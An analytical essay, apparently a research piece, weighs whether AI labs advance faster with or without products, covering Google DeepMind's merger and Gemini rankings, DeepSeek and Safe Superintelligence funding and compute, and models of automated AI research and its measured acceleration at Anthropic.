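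DeepMind's *Directors' Report and Financial Statements* for 2024 describes all of the company's revenue as payment from other companies in Alphabet, Google's parent group, for research. The profits since 2020 therefore don't mean that DeepMind found outside customers, and Alphabet in effect decides whether it makes a profit. The accounts also show little of what changed in 2023, because other Alphabet companies employ the staff, and the directors state that the merger with Google Brain that year had no impact on the company's operations.

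DeepMind produced a lot of science with Google's money. In 2016 its AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go, four games to one. AlphaFold2, which predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its genetic sequence, won Hassabis and his colleague John Jumper a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* reports that more than two million researchers in 190 countries have used AlphaFold2. According to Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race* (2026), Google's cash let the lab's scientists do this kind of work without worrying as much about revenue.

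### Language models that stayed inside Google

Google's researchers were also doing some of the best work on language models, but the public couldn't use the results. In 2017 they published the transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models. Google announced a conversational model called LaMDA in 2021 but didn't make it generally available. In April 2022 Google described PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter model that beat earlier models on 28 of 29 standard language tasks in the company's own tests. DeepMind had published the Chinchilla scaling law less than a week before.

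In early 2022 Google may have been at or close to the frontier, and it looked further behind than it was because it had no product. But OpenAI finished training GPT-4 that August, three months before it released ChatGPT, and Google had nothing as good until late 2023.

The events of 2022 are weak evidence that product labs beat research labs. OpenAI had been selling access to its models since 2020, but it had no mass-market product while it was building GPT-4. The lead that alarmed Google came mostly from research OpenAI did before it had hundreds of millions of users. OpenAI had put much of its effort into making language models larger. Google had more money and more researchers, but it divided them between two labs and many subjects, including games and proteins.

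### The response to ChatGPT

Google declared its "code red" in late 2022 because it feared ChatGPT would take users from its search engine. It opened its chatbot, Bard, to the public in March 2023, a week after OpenAI released GPT-4. On 20 April it merged Google Brain and DeepMind into a single lab, Google DeepMind, led by Hassabis. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that one team with Google's computing resources would "significantly accelerate our progress in AI" (Alba and Love, 2023).

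Hassabis presented the merger as both a step toward general AI and a commercial necessity. In his message to staff (Google DeepMind, 2023), he recalled that when the lab was founded, many people thought general AI was decades away. He also said the lab needed "greater speed, stronger collaboration and execution", according to Data Center Dynamics. Pichai announced that the first big joint project would be a series of multimodal models, which handle images and sound as well as text. These models became Gemini.

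In October 2024 Google moved the team that built the Gemini app into the lab too, so the people who trained the models and the people who turned them into a chatbot now worked for the same boss. The Next Web's *Demis Hassabis says Google DeepMind had to return to its startup roots* reports that the app had about 750 million monthly users by the end of 2025 and that the pace of releases increased sharply.

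### Google's record since the merger

Google announced the first Gemini models in December 2023. It reported that the largest, Gemini Ultra, scored 90.0% on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, while GPT-4 scored 86.4%. But Gemini Ultra had worked through each question many times, while GPT-4 had seen five sample questions and made one attempt. When tested the same way as GPT-4, Gemini Ultra scored 83.7%. Google released Gemini Ultra to the public in February 2024, so it matched OpenAI's best model about 11 months after GPT-4's release.

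By November 2025, Google's Gemini 3 had outperformed all its rivals and pushed OpenAI into a code red of its own, according to Nolan (2026), *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*. Nine months later, Google's best released model, Gemini 3.6 Flash, ranked behind models from Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI, Meta and one or two Chinese labs on the Intelligence Index, which the company Artificial Analysis compiles from its tests of AI models.

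| Date | Google's best model | Position |
|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | Gemini Ultra | About level with GPT-4, then 11 months old |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 | First |
| August 2026 | Gemini 3.6 Flash | Behind at least five other labs |
| 30 September 2026 | Gemini 4 Argon | 53 on the index, level with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra |
| 27 October 2026 | Gemini 4 Argon | 50 on a new version of the index, 8 points behind the leader |
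| 28 October 2026 | Gemini 4 Carbon | First with 59, one point ahead of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 |
| Mid-November 2026 | Gemini 4 Carbon | Behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 65 |

The jump in September was large. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) gives Google's previous large model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, 30 points on the same version of the index. But small differences on the index mean little. Argon and GPT-6 Astra were tied at 53 in September. Artificial Analysis (2026) then replaced or revised most of its tests, and Argon scored 50 and Astra 57. The new version weights coding, science, office work and general knowledge equally, and different weights could easily put a different lab first.

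Carbon led Claude Opus 5.5 by a single point, so it is safer to say that Google had caught up than that it had won. Carbon came first in four of the nine tests, including one of scientific research tasks, and second to Opus 5.5 on a separate index of coding agents, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). Only selected users had access at that point, and Google made the model generally available on 10 November (Kavukcuoglu, *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*, 2026). Within days Fable 5.2 had passed it, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*.

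Carbon did better in user votes than on the index. At the end of November, Google's models held the first three places in a ranking based on blind votes between pairs of answers. Carbon was first and Argon second, though the gap between them was within the margin of error. ITHome's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), a Chinese weekly report on the ranking, listed Carbon fourth for building web pages, behind three Anthropic models.

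Google was a product company throughout these three years, but its position rose, fell and rose again, so product focus alone can't explain those changes.

### The model that never came out

Google presented Gemini 3.5 Pro at its developer conference in May 2026 and promised to release it in June. Nolan reports that Google had missed three release dates by August. Google eventually shelved the model, and customers waited more than seven months between large Gemini models.

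Three DeepMind engineers told Nolan that the delays came from giving coding too little priority. One traced the mistake to the summer of 2025, when Google was busy protecting its search traffic and trying to beat OpenAI at chat while rivals moved ahead in coding and agents. A Google spokesperson conceded that the company needed to improve in both areas and said its teams were working on it.

If the engineers are right, Google's existing products steered its research in ways that made its models less capable. Critics of product focus worry about this kind of narrowing of the research agenda. But the rivals that got ahead were selling products too. Anthropic had Claude Code and OpenAI had Codex, both coding agents for programmers. Google's trouble seems to have come from having the wrong customers in mind, which fits Brockman's point about people who use a chatbot for search. A lab with no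 customers would have avoided that mistake, but it would also have missed programmers' feedback about its model's weaknesses in coding.

The engineers' account has the usual weaknesses. They spoke anonymously during a reorganisation that upset many of their colleagues, and they already knew how important coding had become. None of them could know how good Gemini 3.5 Pro would have been with different priorities.

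On 5 August Hassabis gave up day-to-day control of the lab to become its chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist. He wrote to staff that he wanted "time and space to focus on the big picture". Koray Kavukcuoglu, the lab's chief technology officer, took over and now reports directly to Pichai. Some engineers saw this as Google absorbing DeepMind, but Google said the lab would keep its research autonomy. The tighter control probably doesn't explain most of Argon's success eight weeks later. Google had said before the reshuffle that it was already training Gemini 4, so most of the important decisions had probably been made under Hassabis.

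### Did researchers leave because of products?

"Anyone who joined before 2023 thought they were joining an AI research lab," a former DeepMind engineer says in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026), but "suddenly they were asked to build products for Google." The article cites Zeki Data, a British company that uses public information to track research and engineering staff. By its count, DeepMind hired about 12 such people for each one who left in the second quarter of 2023, but only about two in the third quarter of 2026. DeepMind also lost ground to rivals across Europe, Africa and the Middle East, where its share of these hires fell from 49% in 2022–23 to 18.6% three years later.

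These figures fit the engineer's complaint, but where people went does not. In the latest year, 60% of those who left went to companies that were also racing to release products: 25% to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. Anthropic, which depends on sales of Claude, hired 22 people in 2025 for each one it lost. Staff told Nolan about other reasons for leaving, including large pay offers, low morale after the delays, and the chance to own shares in OpenAI or Anthropic before they went public.

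Researchers who left to start their own labs are better evidence that product work drives scientists away. David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, left after nearly 13 years and founded Ineffable Intelligence. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, left in August 2026 with three other senior researchers to found Discovery Loop. Money may have mattered even in these cases, since investors were putting more than a billion dollars into start-ups like Silver's.

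Zeki also concluded that DeepMind had a net loss of expertise in language models, because specialists in these and multimodal systems made up 19.2% of departures in the past year but only 15.6% of hires. That doesn't follow if DeepMind hired two people for each one it lost. For every 100 departures, it would have lost 19 of these specialists and gained 31, even if their share of the staff fell. The figures don't measure whether the new specialists were as good as Noam Shazeer, a leader of Gemini who left for OpenAI in June.

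People usually cite the AlphaFold team as an example of DeepMind favoring Gemini over science. The AlphaFold2 paper listed 29 authors, and 13 have left since it came out in 2021. That is about 11% a year, which isn't high for a technology company. The Financial Times reported in July 2026 that DeepMind had moved most of the original authors to other work in the preceding year. Some went to Gemini projects, and others to enzyme design, genomics, nuclear fusion or Alphabet's drug-discovery company. Zeki found that DeepMind was gaining specialists in robotics and in machine learning for science. The lab also kept producing research after the merger, including AlphaFold 3 in 2024 and, in 2025, AlphaEvolve, which uses Gemini to find new algorithms.

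Research too new to have a name is the work most likely to have suffered. Outsiders can't count these losses the way they can count papers on proteins, because they don't see which unusual ideas about learning researchers dropped to help with Gemini.

### Keeping results secret

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported, citing seven current and former DeepMind scientists, that the lab had made it harder to publish research. Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) reproduces part of the report. The lab held back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months, and researchers often had to persuade several colleagues that a paper was worth publishing. "I cannot imagine us putting out the transformer papers for general use now," one current researcher said. The lab also reportedly held back work that made Google's own models look weak or that exposed flaws in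 OpenAI's. DeepMind said it remained committed to publishing.

Google published the transformer, and OpenAI used it to build the models that overtook Google's. A company that competes for customers has good reason not to let that happen again. Withholding research probably does little harm to the company's own models, at least at first, because its researchers can still read the unpublished work. But other labs have to rediscover the same things, so commercial competition could slow the field as a whole even while each lab works as fast as it can. The head of Iris.ai, a European start-up, made a similar complaint in The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025).

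A six-month delay is fairly mild, though, and a government lab that treated its methods as military secrets would share much less. It might also have trouble recruiting, as DeepMind did. Tom Hurd, Zeki's founder, notes that DeepMind's hiring got worse around the time it tightened the rules, and the company's researchers think the tighter rules may have put off scientists who wanted to publish.

### Two explanations for the recovery

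Hassabis thinks the merged lab had to go back to working like a start-up. On this reading, DeepMind's research era was brilliant but unfocused, and fear of losing search to ChatGPT made Google do what it should have done in 2020. Hassabis's biographer, Sebastian Mallaby, told Axios in March 2026 that the big surprise was that "Google plus Demis counterpunched so effectively". He said this during Google's good run, before Gemini 3.5 Pro was delayed.

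A less favorable interpretation is that Google was relying on earlier research. The transformer, the Chinchilla law and the first of Google's own AI chips all date from before the merger. AlphaGo had also already shown that a system could get much better through reinforcement learning, which labs now use to train reasoning models. If DeepMind's staff spend the 2020s improving Gemini, they may not have comparable ideas to draw on in the 2030s. This can't be checked yet. The transformer took more than five years to become the basis of a mass-market chatbot, and an equally important idea from 2024 might still seem minor.

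Other changes in 2023 offer an alternative to both explanations. After ChatGPT, Google knew which kind of model to build and roughly how good it could be. It could skip many of the experiments that OpenAI had needed, so under almost any management it would probably have advanced faster than OpenAI had. That helps to explain how Google drew level in 2024, but not how Gemini 3 and Carbon took first place, since there was no better model to copy.

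Google's lab also had far more compute than before the merger. Training compute for frontier models grew about fivefold a year, or more than 60-fold between the merger and the release of Gemini 3. Any lab would have built much better models with that increase. But OpenAI and Anthropic were growing quickly too, so more compute explains Google's rise in the ranking only if its share of the industry's training chips grew. Google doesn't publish the figures needed to check this.

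The merger is the hardest change to separate from the turn to products, because Google did both at once and for the same reason. Two teams that had competed for chips and trained separate models began to train one together. An advocate of a public lab could fairly cite this as evidence for their side, since most proposals for such a lab would pool chips and researchers from several companies. But Google's experience is equally consistent with pooling having produced all the gains and with the product focus having produced them all.

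The years before 2023 are harder for that advocate to explain. DeepMind then had a patient owner, hardly any commercial duties and a founding aim of building general AI, which is close to what a public lab is supposed to offer. It did superb work on Go and proteins, while a smaller and poorer lab made the bet on language models that has driven the field since. DeepMind was free to choose its own approach to general AI, and for several years it seems to have chosen the slower one.

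## How have labs without a product focus fared?

DeepSeek, the most successful lab that treats products as secondary, has usually been some months behind the frontier and has had far less money than the leaders. Safe Superintelligence (SSI), which sells nothing, has raised about $8 billion and doesn't seem to have shown a model publicly yet. Neither has overtaken the commercial labs, so their records give little support to the idea that a lab gets ahead by ignoring customers. Their records don't refute it either, because DeepSeek has been short of chips and SSI is only about two and a half years old.

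### A lab funded by a hedge fund

Like DeepMind before 2023, DeepSeek had an owner that made its money elsewhere. Liang Wenfeng founded the lab in 2023 with funding from High-Flyer, a hedge fund he had co-founded, which uses AI to trade Chinese shares. High-Flyer had already built a cluster of about 10,000 A100s, Nvidia's leading chips before the H100.

Liang told the Chinese news site 36Kr in May 2023 that he had talked to venture capitalists, but that they wanted a product soon because they would eventually need to sell their stakes. He thought a lab that put research first would struggle to get money from them. In a second interview, in July 2024, he said he had no plans to raise money and that his real problem was the American ban on exporting advanced chips. He hoped other companies would build applications on DeepSeek's models, though he didn't rule out building some himself.

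DeepSeek does sell access to its models, and in January 2025 its free chatbot became the most downloaded app in Apple's American store. But serving these users took little compute. DeepSeek reported using an average of about 1,800 H800s on one day at the end of February 2025, slightly fewer than it had used to train DeepSeek-V3. At $2 per chip-hour, that cost $87,000 a day, or $32 million a year, which is less than 2% of what OpenAI spent on inference in 2024. DeepSeek also said it moved chips from serving to research and training at night.

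If every user had paid the full price of its reasoning model, DeepSeek would have earned about $560,000 that day, or $205 million a year. It said its actual revenue was much lower, because the app was free and many customers got discounts. Dropping its customers would therefore have freed few chips and lost DeepSeek little revenue.

### How far behind is DeepSeek?

DeepSeek caught up quickly in its first two years. DeepSeek-V2, released in May 2024, scored 78.5% on MMLU, well below the 86.4% that OpenAI's GPT-4 had scored 14 months earlier. That December, DeepSeek-V3 scored 88.5%, slightly above the 87.2% scored by GPT-4o, which was then seven months old. In January 2025, DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 scored 79.8% on a mathematics competition, compared with 79.2% for OpenAI's o1. OpenAI had released a preview of o1 four months earlier and the full version about six weeks earlier.

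DeepSeek has since fallen further behind the best closed models. It released V4 in April 2026, and its own technical report put the model three to six months behind. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests models for the US government, put the gap at about eight months.

V4 is an open-weight model, meaning anyone can download its weights and run it. Epoch AI estimated in late 2025 that open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average. It later estimated that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. The estimates differ partly because the first measures the lag of open-weight models, including American ones such as Meta's Llama, while the second measures the lag of Chinese models only. Both compare released models, so they leave out any better models that companies haven't released.

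DeepSeek's eight-month lag is still shorter than expected given its compute. With compute growing fourfold a year, a lab with a tenth of OpenAI's compute would be 20 months behind it in compute. DeepSeek doesn't publish its total compute, but it probably has less than a tenth of OpenAI's.

Freedom from product work might explain part of this, but DeepSeek also had the advantage of following others. It built R1 after OpenAI's o1 had shown that reasoning models worked, so it knew the approach was worth trying. It may also have learned directly from rivals' models. Anthropic accused DeepSeek and MiniMax of collecting Claude's answers to train their own models, though it attributed only about 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek.

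Labs that followed others still had some disadvantages. In July 2024, Liang estimated that the best Chinese labs needed about four times as much compute as the best foreign ones to get the same result. He attributed a factor of two to model design and training, and another factor of two to less efficient use of data. By that estimate, Chinese labs' methods were still behind by the equivalent of a year of compute growth, even though some of these labs, like DeepSeek, put research first.

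### Outside investors arrive

In June 2026, nearly two years after Liang said he had no plans to raise money, DeepSeek raised outside money for the first time, about $7.4 billion at a valuation of over $50 billion, according to The Decoder's *DeepSeek takes outside money for the first time*. Two months earlier, people had been discussing a round of at least $300 million at a valuation of $10 billion.

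Liang took care to keep control of DeepSeek. Mint's *DeepSeek becomes China’s most valuable AI startup after over $7.4 billion fundraise* reports that he owned nearly 90% of the company before the round and put in about $3 billion himself. Most outside investors had to join a partnership that he manages, and they have no votes and can't sell for five years. But a state-backed AI fund that invested about $150 million owns its stake directly and can vote. These details come from unnamed people, and The Paypers' *DeepSeek raises USD 7 bln in debut funding round* notes that Reuters could not verify them independently.

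Liang seems to have told investors the same thing he told 36Kr. According to *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry* (Jiang, 2026), he repeatedly reaffirmed his commitment to AGI in the weeks before the deal. But Mint also reports that some investors have pushed DeepSeek to find more ways to charge users. The company is enlarging its teams for agents, which could bring in revenue. Agents are also a research subject, so this is only weak evidence that DeepSeek is changing direction. DeepSeek also made a 75% discount on V4 Pro permanent, so the model's output costs about a thirty-fifth as much as output from OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The low price may mean that Liang doesn't care much about revenue, or that he is competing hard for customers.

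Even with the new money, DeepSeek's budget is far below the leaders'. OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026 and Anthropic $65 billion in May, according to Outlook Business' *China’s AI Start-Up DeepSeek Closes $7.4 Bn Funding Round*. An analyst quoted there argues that DeepSeek has no reason to match American computing budgets while it can't buy the best American chips. A lack of revenue therefore doesn't explain the whole gap, since even a Chinese lab with excellent sales would have trouble buying those chips.

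DeepSeek has also faced demands unrelated to customers. It has spent the past year helping Huawei and other Chinese companies make their chips better at running large models, in line with the government's aim of technological self-sufficiency. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that officials had encouraged DeepSeek to train its next model on Huawei chips, and that technical problems with the chips had delayed the model. A public lab could face similar pressure, since a government that pays for research may want it to help a favoured industry.

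### A lab with nothing to sell

Safe Superintelligence has gone much further than DeepSeek in avoiding products. Ilya Sutskever founded it in June 2024 with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy, a month after leaving OpenAI, where he had been chief scientist. The company states on its website that it has "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence". *Ilya Sutskever left OpenAI after mutinying against Sam Altman* (Hetzner, 2024) reported the founders' promise of "no distraction by management overhead or product cycles".

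Investors put $1 billion into this plan within months, valuing SSI at $5 billion, according to Fortune (2025). By April 2025 SSI had raised another $2 billion and its valuation had reached $32 billion, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI co-founder Sutskever raises $2 billion for AI startup with no product*. It had still not released anything. Having no products didn't protect SSI from competition for staff, and Gross left to join Meta in mid-2025.

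When Patel asked Sutskever in November 2025 how SSI would make money, he replied that it was concentrating on research and that the answer would "reveal itself". He was also less firm about avoiding products than SSI had been in its founding statement. Asked whether SSI still planned to go straight to superintelligence, he said "maybe". He explained that the plan might change because superintelligence might take a long time and because it could be valuable for people to see and use powerful AI before then.

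### Sutskever's claim in numbers

In the same interview, Sutskever argued that inference and product work leave rivals with much less for research than their budgets suggest. The compute figures allow a rough test of this claim.

| | Amount | Period |
|---|---|---|
| SSI, all funding by November 2025 | $3 billion | 17 months |
| OpenAI, research compute | about $8 billion | 2025 |
| Anthropic, research compute | about $4.1 billion | 2025 |
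| SSI, all funding by October 2026 | about $8 billion | 28 months |
| Anthropic, compute for its own work | at least $5.9 billion | First half of 2026 |

If SSI had planned to spend its first $3 billion entirely on compute over three years, it would have had $1 billion a year. OpenAI spent $16.3 billion on cloud compute in 2025. Leaving out the compute that served users reduces the gap from about sixteenfold to about eightfold. If compute grows fourfold a year, SSI would be a year and a half behind instead of two years. Sutskever is right that the gap is smaller than it looks, but most of the lag remains, and this calculation overstates SSI's compute because it leaves out salaries.

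Patel made a similar objection during the interview, citing estimates that OpenAI spent $5 billion to $6 billion a year on experiments alone, more than SSI had raised in total. Sutskever answered that large labs divide their compute among many kinds of model and lines of work, so each gets less. This is a better argument than the one about inference. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* puts SSI's staff at just over 50 in August 2026. If they shared $1 billion of compute a year, each would have about $20 million. OpenAI could give that much to only 400 researchers. It doesn't publish how many researchers it has, but it employs thousands of people, so an SSI researcher may well have more compute than a typical researcher at OpenAI.

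So SSI could probably give one unusual idea more compute than it would get at a larger lab, where some researchers complained that they couldn't get any compute. But OpenAI can try many more ideas at once and give far more compute to one that works.

Sutskever also doubts that proving a new idea requires the most compute. AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition system he helped to create, ran on two graphics chips. No experiment in the original transformer paper used more than 64 chips, which he said were equivalent to about two of today's. Patel pointed out that researchers recognised the transformer's importance only after testing it with more and more compute. He asked how SSI would know which of 50 ideas was the next transformer. Sutskever insisted that SSI had enough compute to prove an idea to itself and others, though he accepted that more would help anyone trying to build the best possible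 system.

### Nvidia's investment

By July 2026, Safe Superintelligence (SSI) had announced an investment by Nvidia and access to the chipmaker's new Vera Rubin systems, which the companies said would increase SSI's compute "by an order of magnitude" (Safe Superintelligence and NVIDIA, 2026). SSI expected the increase within 12 months and wrote that it had "reached the point where our research is worth scaling" (Dina, 2026, *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute*).

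Neither Nvidia nor SSI disclosed the price. Globes puts Nvidia's share at about $5 billion and SSI's total fundraising at $7 billion. Singh, in *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?*, cites The Economist for the same $5 billion but puts the total at $8 billion, which fits better with the $3 billion SSI had raised before. At the rate of early 2026, Anthropic's own work would use $8 billion of compute in about eight months.

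If SSI gets ten times the compute in a year while OpenAI's quadruples, an eightfold gap in research compute would shrink to about threefold. SSI might not be able to afford this for long. If it had been spending $1 billion a year, ten times the compute at the same prices would cost $10 billion a year, more than SSI has ever raised. SSI may have been spending less, and newer chips do more work per dollar. But even if it had been spending $500 million a year and the new chips did twice as much work per dollar, the larger computer would cost $2.5 billion a year, and Nvidia's $5 billion would last two years.

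This is close to what Transformer predicted when SSI launched. Transformer guessed that Sutskever expected to build AGI for around $10 billion through better algorithms, and mentioned funding from a technology giant such as Nvidia as another possibility. SSI has now raised most of the $10 billion and is only beginning to scale up.

Nvidia said it had invested after getting "rare access" to SSI's research. That is some evidence that the research is good, since Nvidia has people who can judge it. But Nvidia also had a commercial reason to invest. SSI had relied mainly on Google's chips, and The Decoder's *Nvidia invests in Ilya Sutskever's AI lab* notes that the deal helps Nvidia hold off Google as a rival supplier. Globes expects SSI to spend much of the money on Nvidia's products.

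The public has had far less information about SSI. When Nvidia invested, SSI had not given a public demonstration in two years, according to Exame's *Nvidia investe na startup mais secreta da IA* (2026). 机器之心's *Ilya新模型要来了？* (2026), a Chinese report from late August, adds that SSI had published no research.

The same report collected rumours that this was about to change. Gavin Baker, whose fund has invested in SSI, had said on a podcast that the lab planned to release its first model that month. Martin Casado of Andreessen Horowitz, which has also invested in SSI, wrote that he had tried a new model that would be the most important release of the year, but he didn't name it. People guessed that it was SSI's and that it could keep learning after training, which Tworek had wanted to work on at OpenAI. SSI doesn't seem to have released a model by the end of November.

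The delay alone doesn't show that the research failed. SSI never promised regular releases, so its silence is consistent with either being close to a breakthrough or having found nothing. Investors can ask to see the work, but outsiders have almost no evidence for judging whether avoiding products helped.

### Other labs that put off selling

Investors call young companies like SSI "neolabs". The Economist counted 29 founded over two years, Singh reports, which had raised a total of $23 billion. Fewer than 35% had released anything commercial, and only slightly more than half had published code. Radical Ventures, an investment firm, counts more than 40 neolabs and $40 billion raised over three years. Anthropic raised more than that in its May 2026 round alone.

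Much of this money has gone to a few labs. *The Virgin Unicorns*, an online essay on AI start-ups with nothing to sell, lists Project Prometheus, which Jeff Bezos co-founded, as having raised $16.2 billion, twice SSI's total. Prometheus and SSI together have raised more than The Economist's figure for all 29 labs, so the counts must cover different companies or dates.

Thinking Machines Lab began selling much sooner. Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer, launched it in February 2025 and raised $2 billion at a $12 billion valuation. That October it released Tinker, a service that lets researchers and developers adapt AI models to their own needs. Tinker probably distracts the lab less than a chatbot would, because its customers do the same kind of work as the lab's own staff. The lab still lost people to OpenAI, a product company, including co-founder Barret Zoph, who returned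 there in January 2026.

These labs are too new to compare with OpenAI or Google on results. Their funding is also weak evidence of how fast they can make progress. FutureSearch, a forecasting company that worked on the AI 2027 timelines, argues that investors in neolabs expect today's language models to stop improving. On that view, an investor might back a research-first lab because slow progress elsewhere would leave time for a different approach to work. The investor needn't believe that a lab without customers would be faster at improving the kind of model that Anthropic and OpenAI sell.

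### Who can afford to have no product

Very few people could have started these labs. Sutskever raised billions largely on his reputation, Liang had a hedge fund, and Bezos has one of the world's largest fortunes. Labs with such founders would probably do better than average whether or not they sold anything, so simply comparing them with product-focused labs should make the research-first approach look better than it is. Even so, none of them has clearly reached the frontier of general capability, which counts somewhat against the approach.

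Another selection effect works in the opposite direction, because a research-first lab that succeeds often starts selling products, and people then stop counting it as research-first. OpenAI trained GPT-3, the model that established its lead in language, before it began selling access to its models. Anthropic spent about two years on research before it released Claude in March 2023. Anyone who looks only at labs that still have no products will miss the two most successful labs that started without any.

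Both companies began selling products as frontier training was becoming too expensive for the money they had raised on research alone. Delaying products may therefore work well while a lab is looking for a method it can test cheaply, but less well once it has found a method and needs to train it at full scale. SSI says it has just reached that point. If its method works, SSI will have to start selling products or find someone willing to pay for a bigger computer every year.

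## What if a lab used its models to automate AI research instead of selling them?

A lab that used its models to automate AI research instead of selling them would probably gain little today. Commercial labs already use their own models heavily for research, and their staff struggle to keep up with what the models produce. The gain could be much larger once models can do research without close supervision, because the chips that had served customers could then run more AI researchers.

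### How research could speed itself up

An AI model can write the code for an experiment, run it and suggest what to try next. Some experiments lead to better methods, which give the lab either a more capable model or one that does the same work with less compute. The lab can then do more research on the same chips and find the next improvement sooner. Forethought calls the self-sustaining form of this process a software intelligence explosion, because it wouldn't need new chips.

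Good ideas usually become harder to find as a field advances, so progress could also slow down. Suppose that AI models do all of a lab's research on a fixed number of chips. Each time algorithmic efficiency doubles, the lab can run twice as many AI researchers. Progress speeds up only if the next doubling takes less than twice as much work as the last. This happens when each doubling of total research effort to date more than doubles efficiency.

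If each doubling of total effort yields *r* doublings of efficiency, then each doubling of efficiency takes

2^(1/*r*) ÷ 2

times as long as the one before. The table below assumes that the first doubling takes six months. It also compares two labs after a year: one with products, and one that gives its AI researchers 1.5 times as much compute, which is about the most that Anthropic could have gained by dropping its customers in early 2026.

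| *r* | Time for the first three doublings | Efficiency after a year, product lab | Efficiency after a year, lab with 1.5 times the compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6, 12 and 24 months | 3 times | 4 times |
| 1 | 6, 6 and 6 months | 4 times | 8 times |
| 1.5 | 6, 4.8 and 3.8 months | 4.9 times | 18 times |

The six-month figure is invented. The formula must also break down at some point, because with *r* at 1.5 it gives infinite efficiency after 29 months. Still, it explains why people who expect strong feedback care so much about small head starts. The same 50% advantage in compute leaves the lab without customers a third more efficient than its rival if *r* is 0.5, and 3.7 times as efficient if *r* is 1.5.

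The table keeps each lab's chips fixed, but a lab can use revenue to buy more. In the earlier model of two labs, the product lab's compute quadrupled every year while the research lab's doubled, and after 12 months both had used the same total amount of research compute. Under this formula, a lab's efficiency depends only on how much research compute it has used since the start, so the labs are also equally efficient at 12 months, however strong the feedback is. Stronger feedback widens the research lab's lead before then and the product lab's lead afterwards, so a research lab would have to do something decisive in the first year.

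The usual objection is that experiments need compute, however many AI researchers a lab has. Suppose that quadrupling the number of AI researchers only doubles the useful work they do, because they have to share the chips for experiments. Progress then keeps accelerating only if each doubling of total effort yields more than two doublings of efficiency. An *r* of 1.5 would no longer be enough, and each doubling of efficiency would take about 12% longer than the last.

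But better methods also reduce the compute that experiments need. If training a test model takes half as much compute, the same chips can test twice as many ideas. Compute is a tighter limit for ideas that work only at large scale, since a lab has to test those on something close to its biggest models.

### What the labs report

The labs publish many figures on how much they use their own models, but outsiders can check very few of them. Claude wrote 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's codebase in September 2026, according to prospectus figures in Mint. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* claims that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. Anthropic also says it merged about 2,500 code changes a day in May 2026 and more than 30,000 a day in September (Zinner 2026, *Better Models, Better Tools, or a Positive Feedback Loop?*).

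The amount of code a lab produces is a poor measure of its research. Claude's coding produced so many changes that they overwhelmed Anthropic's system for storing code, and a team of seven had to build a new one with Claude's help. Building it didn't directly improve any model.

In a more informative test, Anthropic gives each new model the same program for training a small AI model, and the new model has to make it run faster without failing a set of checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. Anthropic warns that the speedup depends on how much room for improvement the original program leaves, so real training runs don't get 52 times faster. The comparison still suggests that the models had become much better at one common research task.

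OpenAI reports that the number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August 2026, though it notes that its compute had also grown a lot. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that researchers' use of coding agents at OpenAI has recently been doubling roughly every month. Epoch AI valued this use at the prices OpenAI charges customers, not at what the computing cost OpenAI. This pace can't last long, because doubling every month for a year would be about a 4,000-fold increase.

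At Anthropic, people have become the limiting factor. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026), a study published by the company, found that by August 2026 AI agents worked six hours for every hour employees worked. Even employees in non-technical jobs would need half their working week to read everything their agents wrote. Many now spend time building tools to keep track of the agents.

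If Anthropic gave its own agents the chips that serve its customers, the agents could work many more hours, but the staff couldn't check the results. The extra work would be useful mainly where software can check it, as in the speed test. Anthropic would gain much more from the chips if it could trust agents to choose experiments and judge the results themselves.

### How much has research sped up?

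The best outside evidence comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Its staff spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had been between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought the true multiple could easily be 1.3 or 3.

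METR was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused the change. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI. If the pace doubled from one year of progress per year to two, AI would account for 0.8 of the extra year, or nearly ten months. Freeing Anthropic's serving chips would have provided a one-time gain of at most about three and a half months of compute growth. Research automation therefore seems to matter much more than the chips customers use, and Anthropic got this benefit while selling Claude.

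The estimate is uncertain. It depends on an index of benchmark scores, and different ways of analysing the scores give anything from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). Including other labs' models reduces the estimate to 1.4. The benchmarks mostly contain tasks with clear answers, so harder kinds of work may have improved less. METR also acknowledged that progress from 2023 to 2025 might have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster (Infobae, *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA*, 2026).

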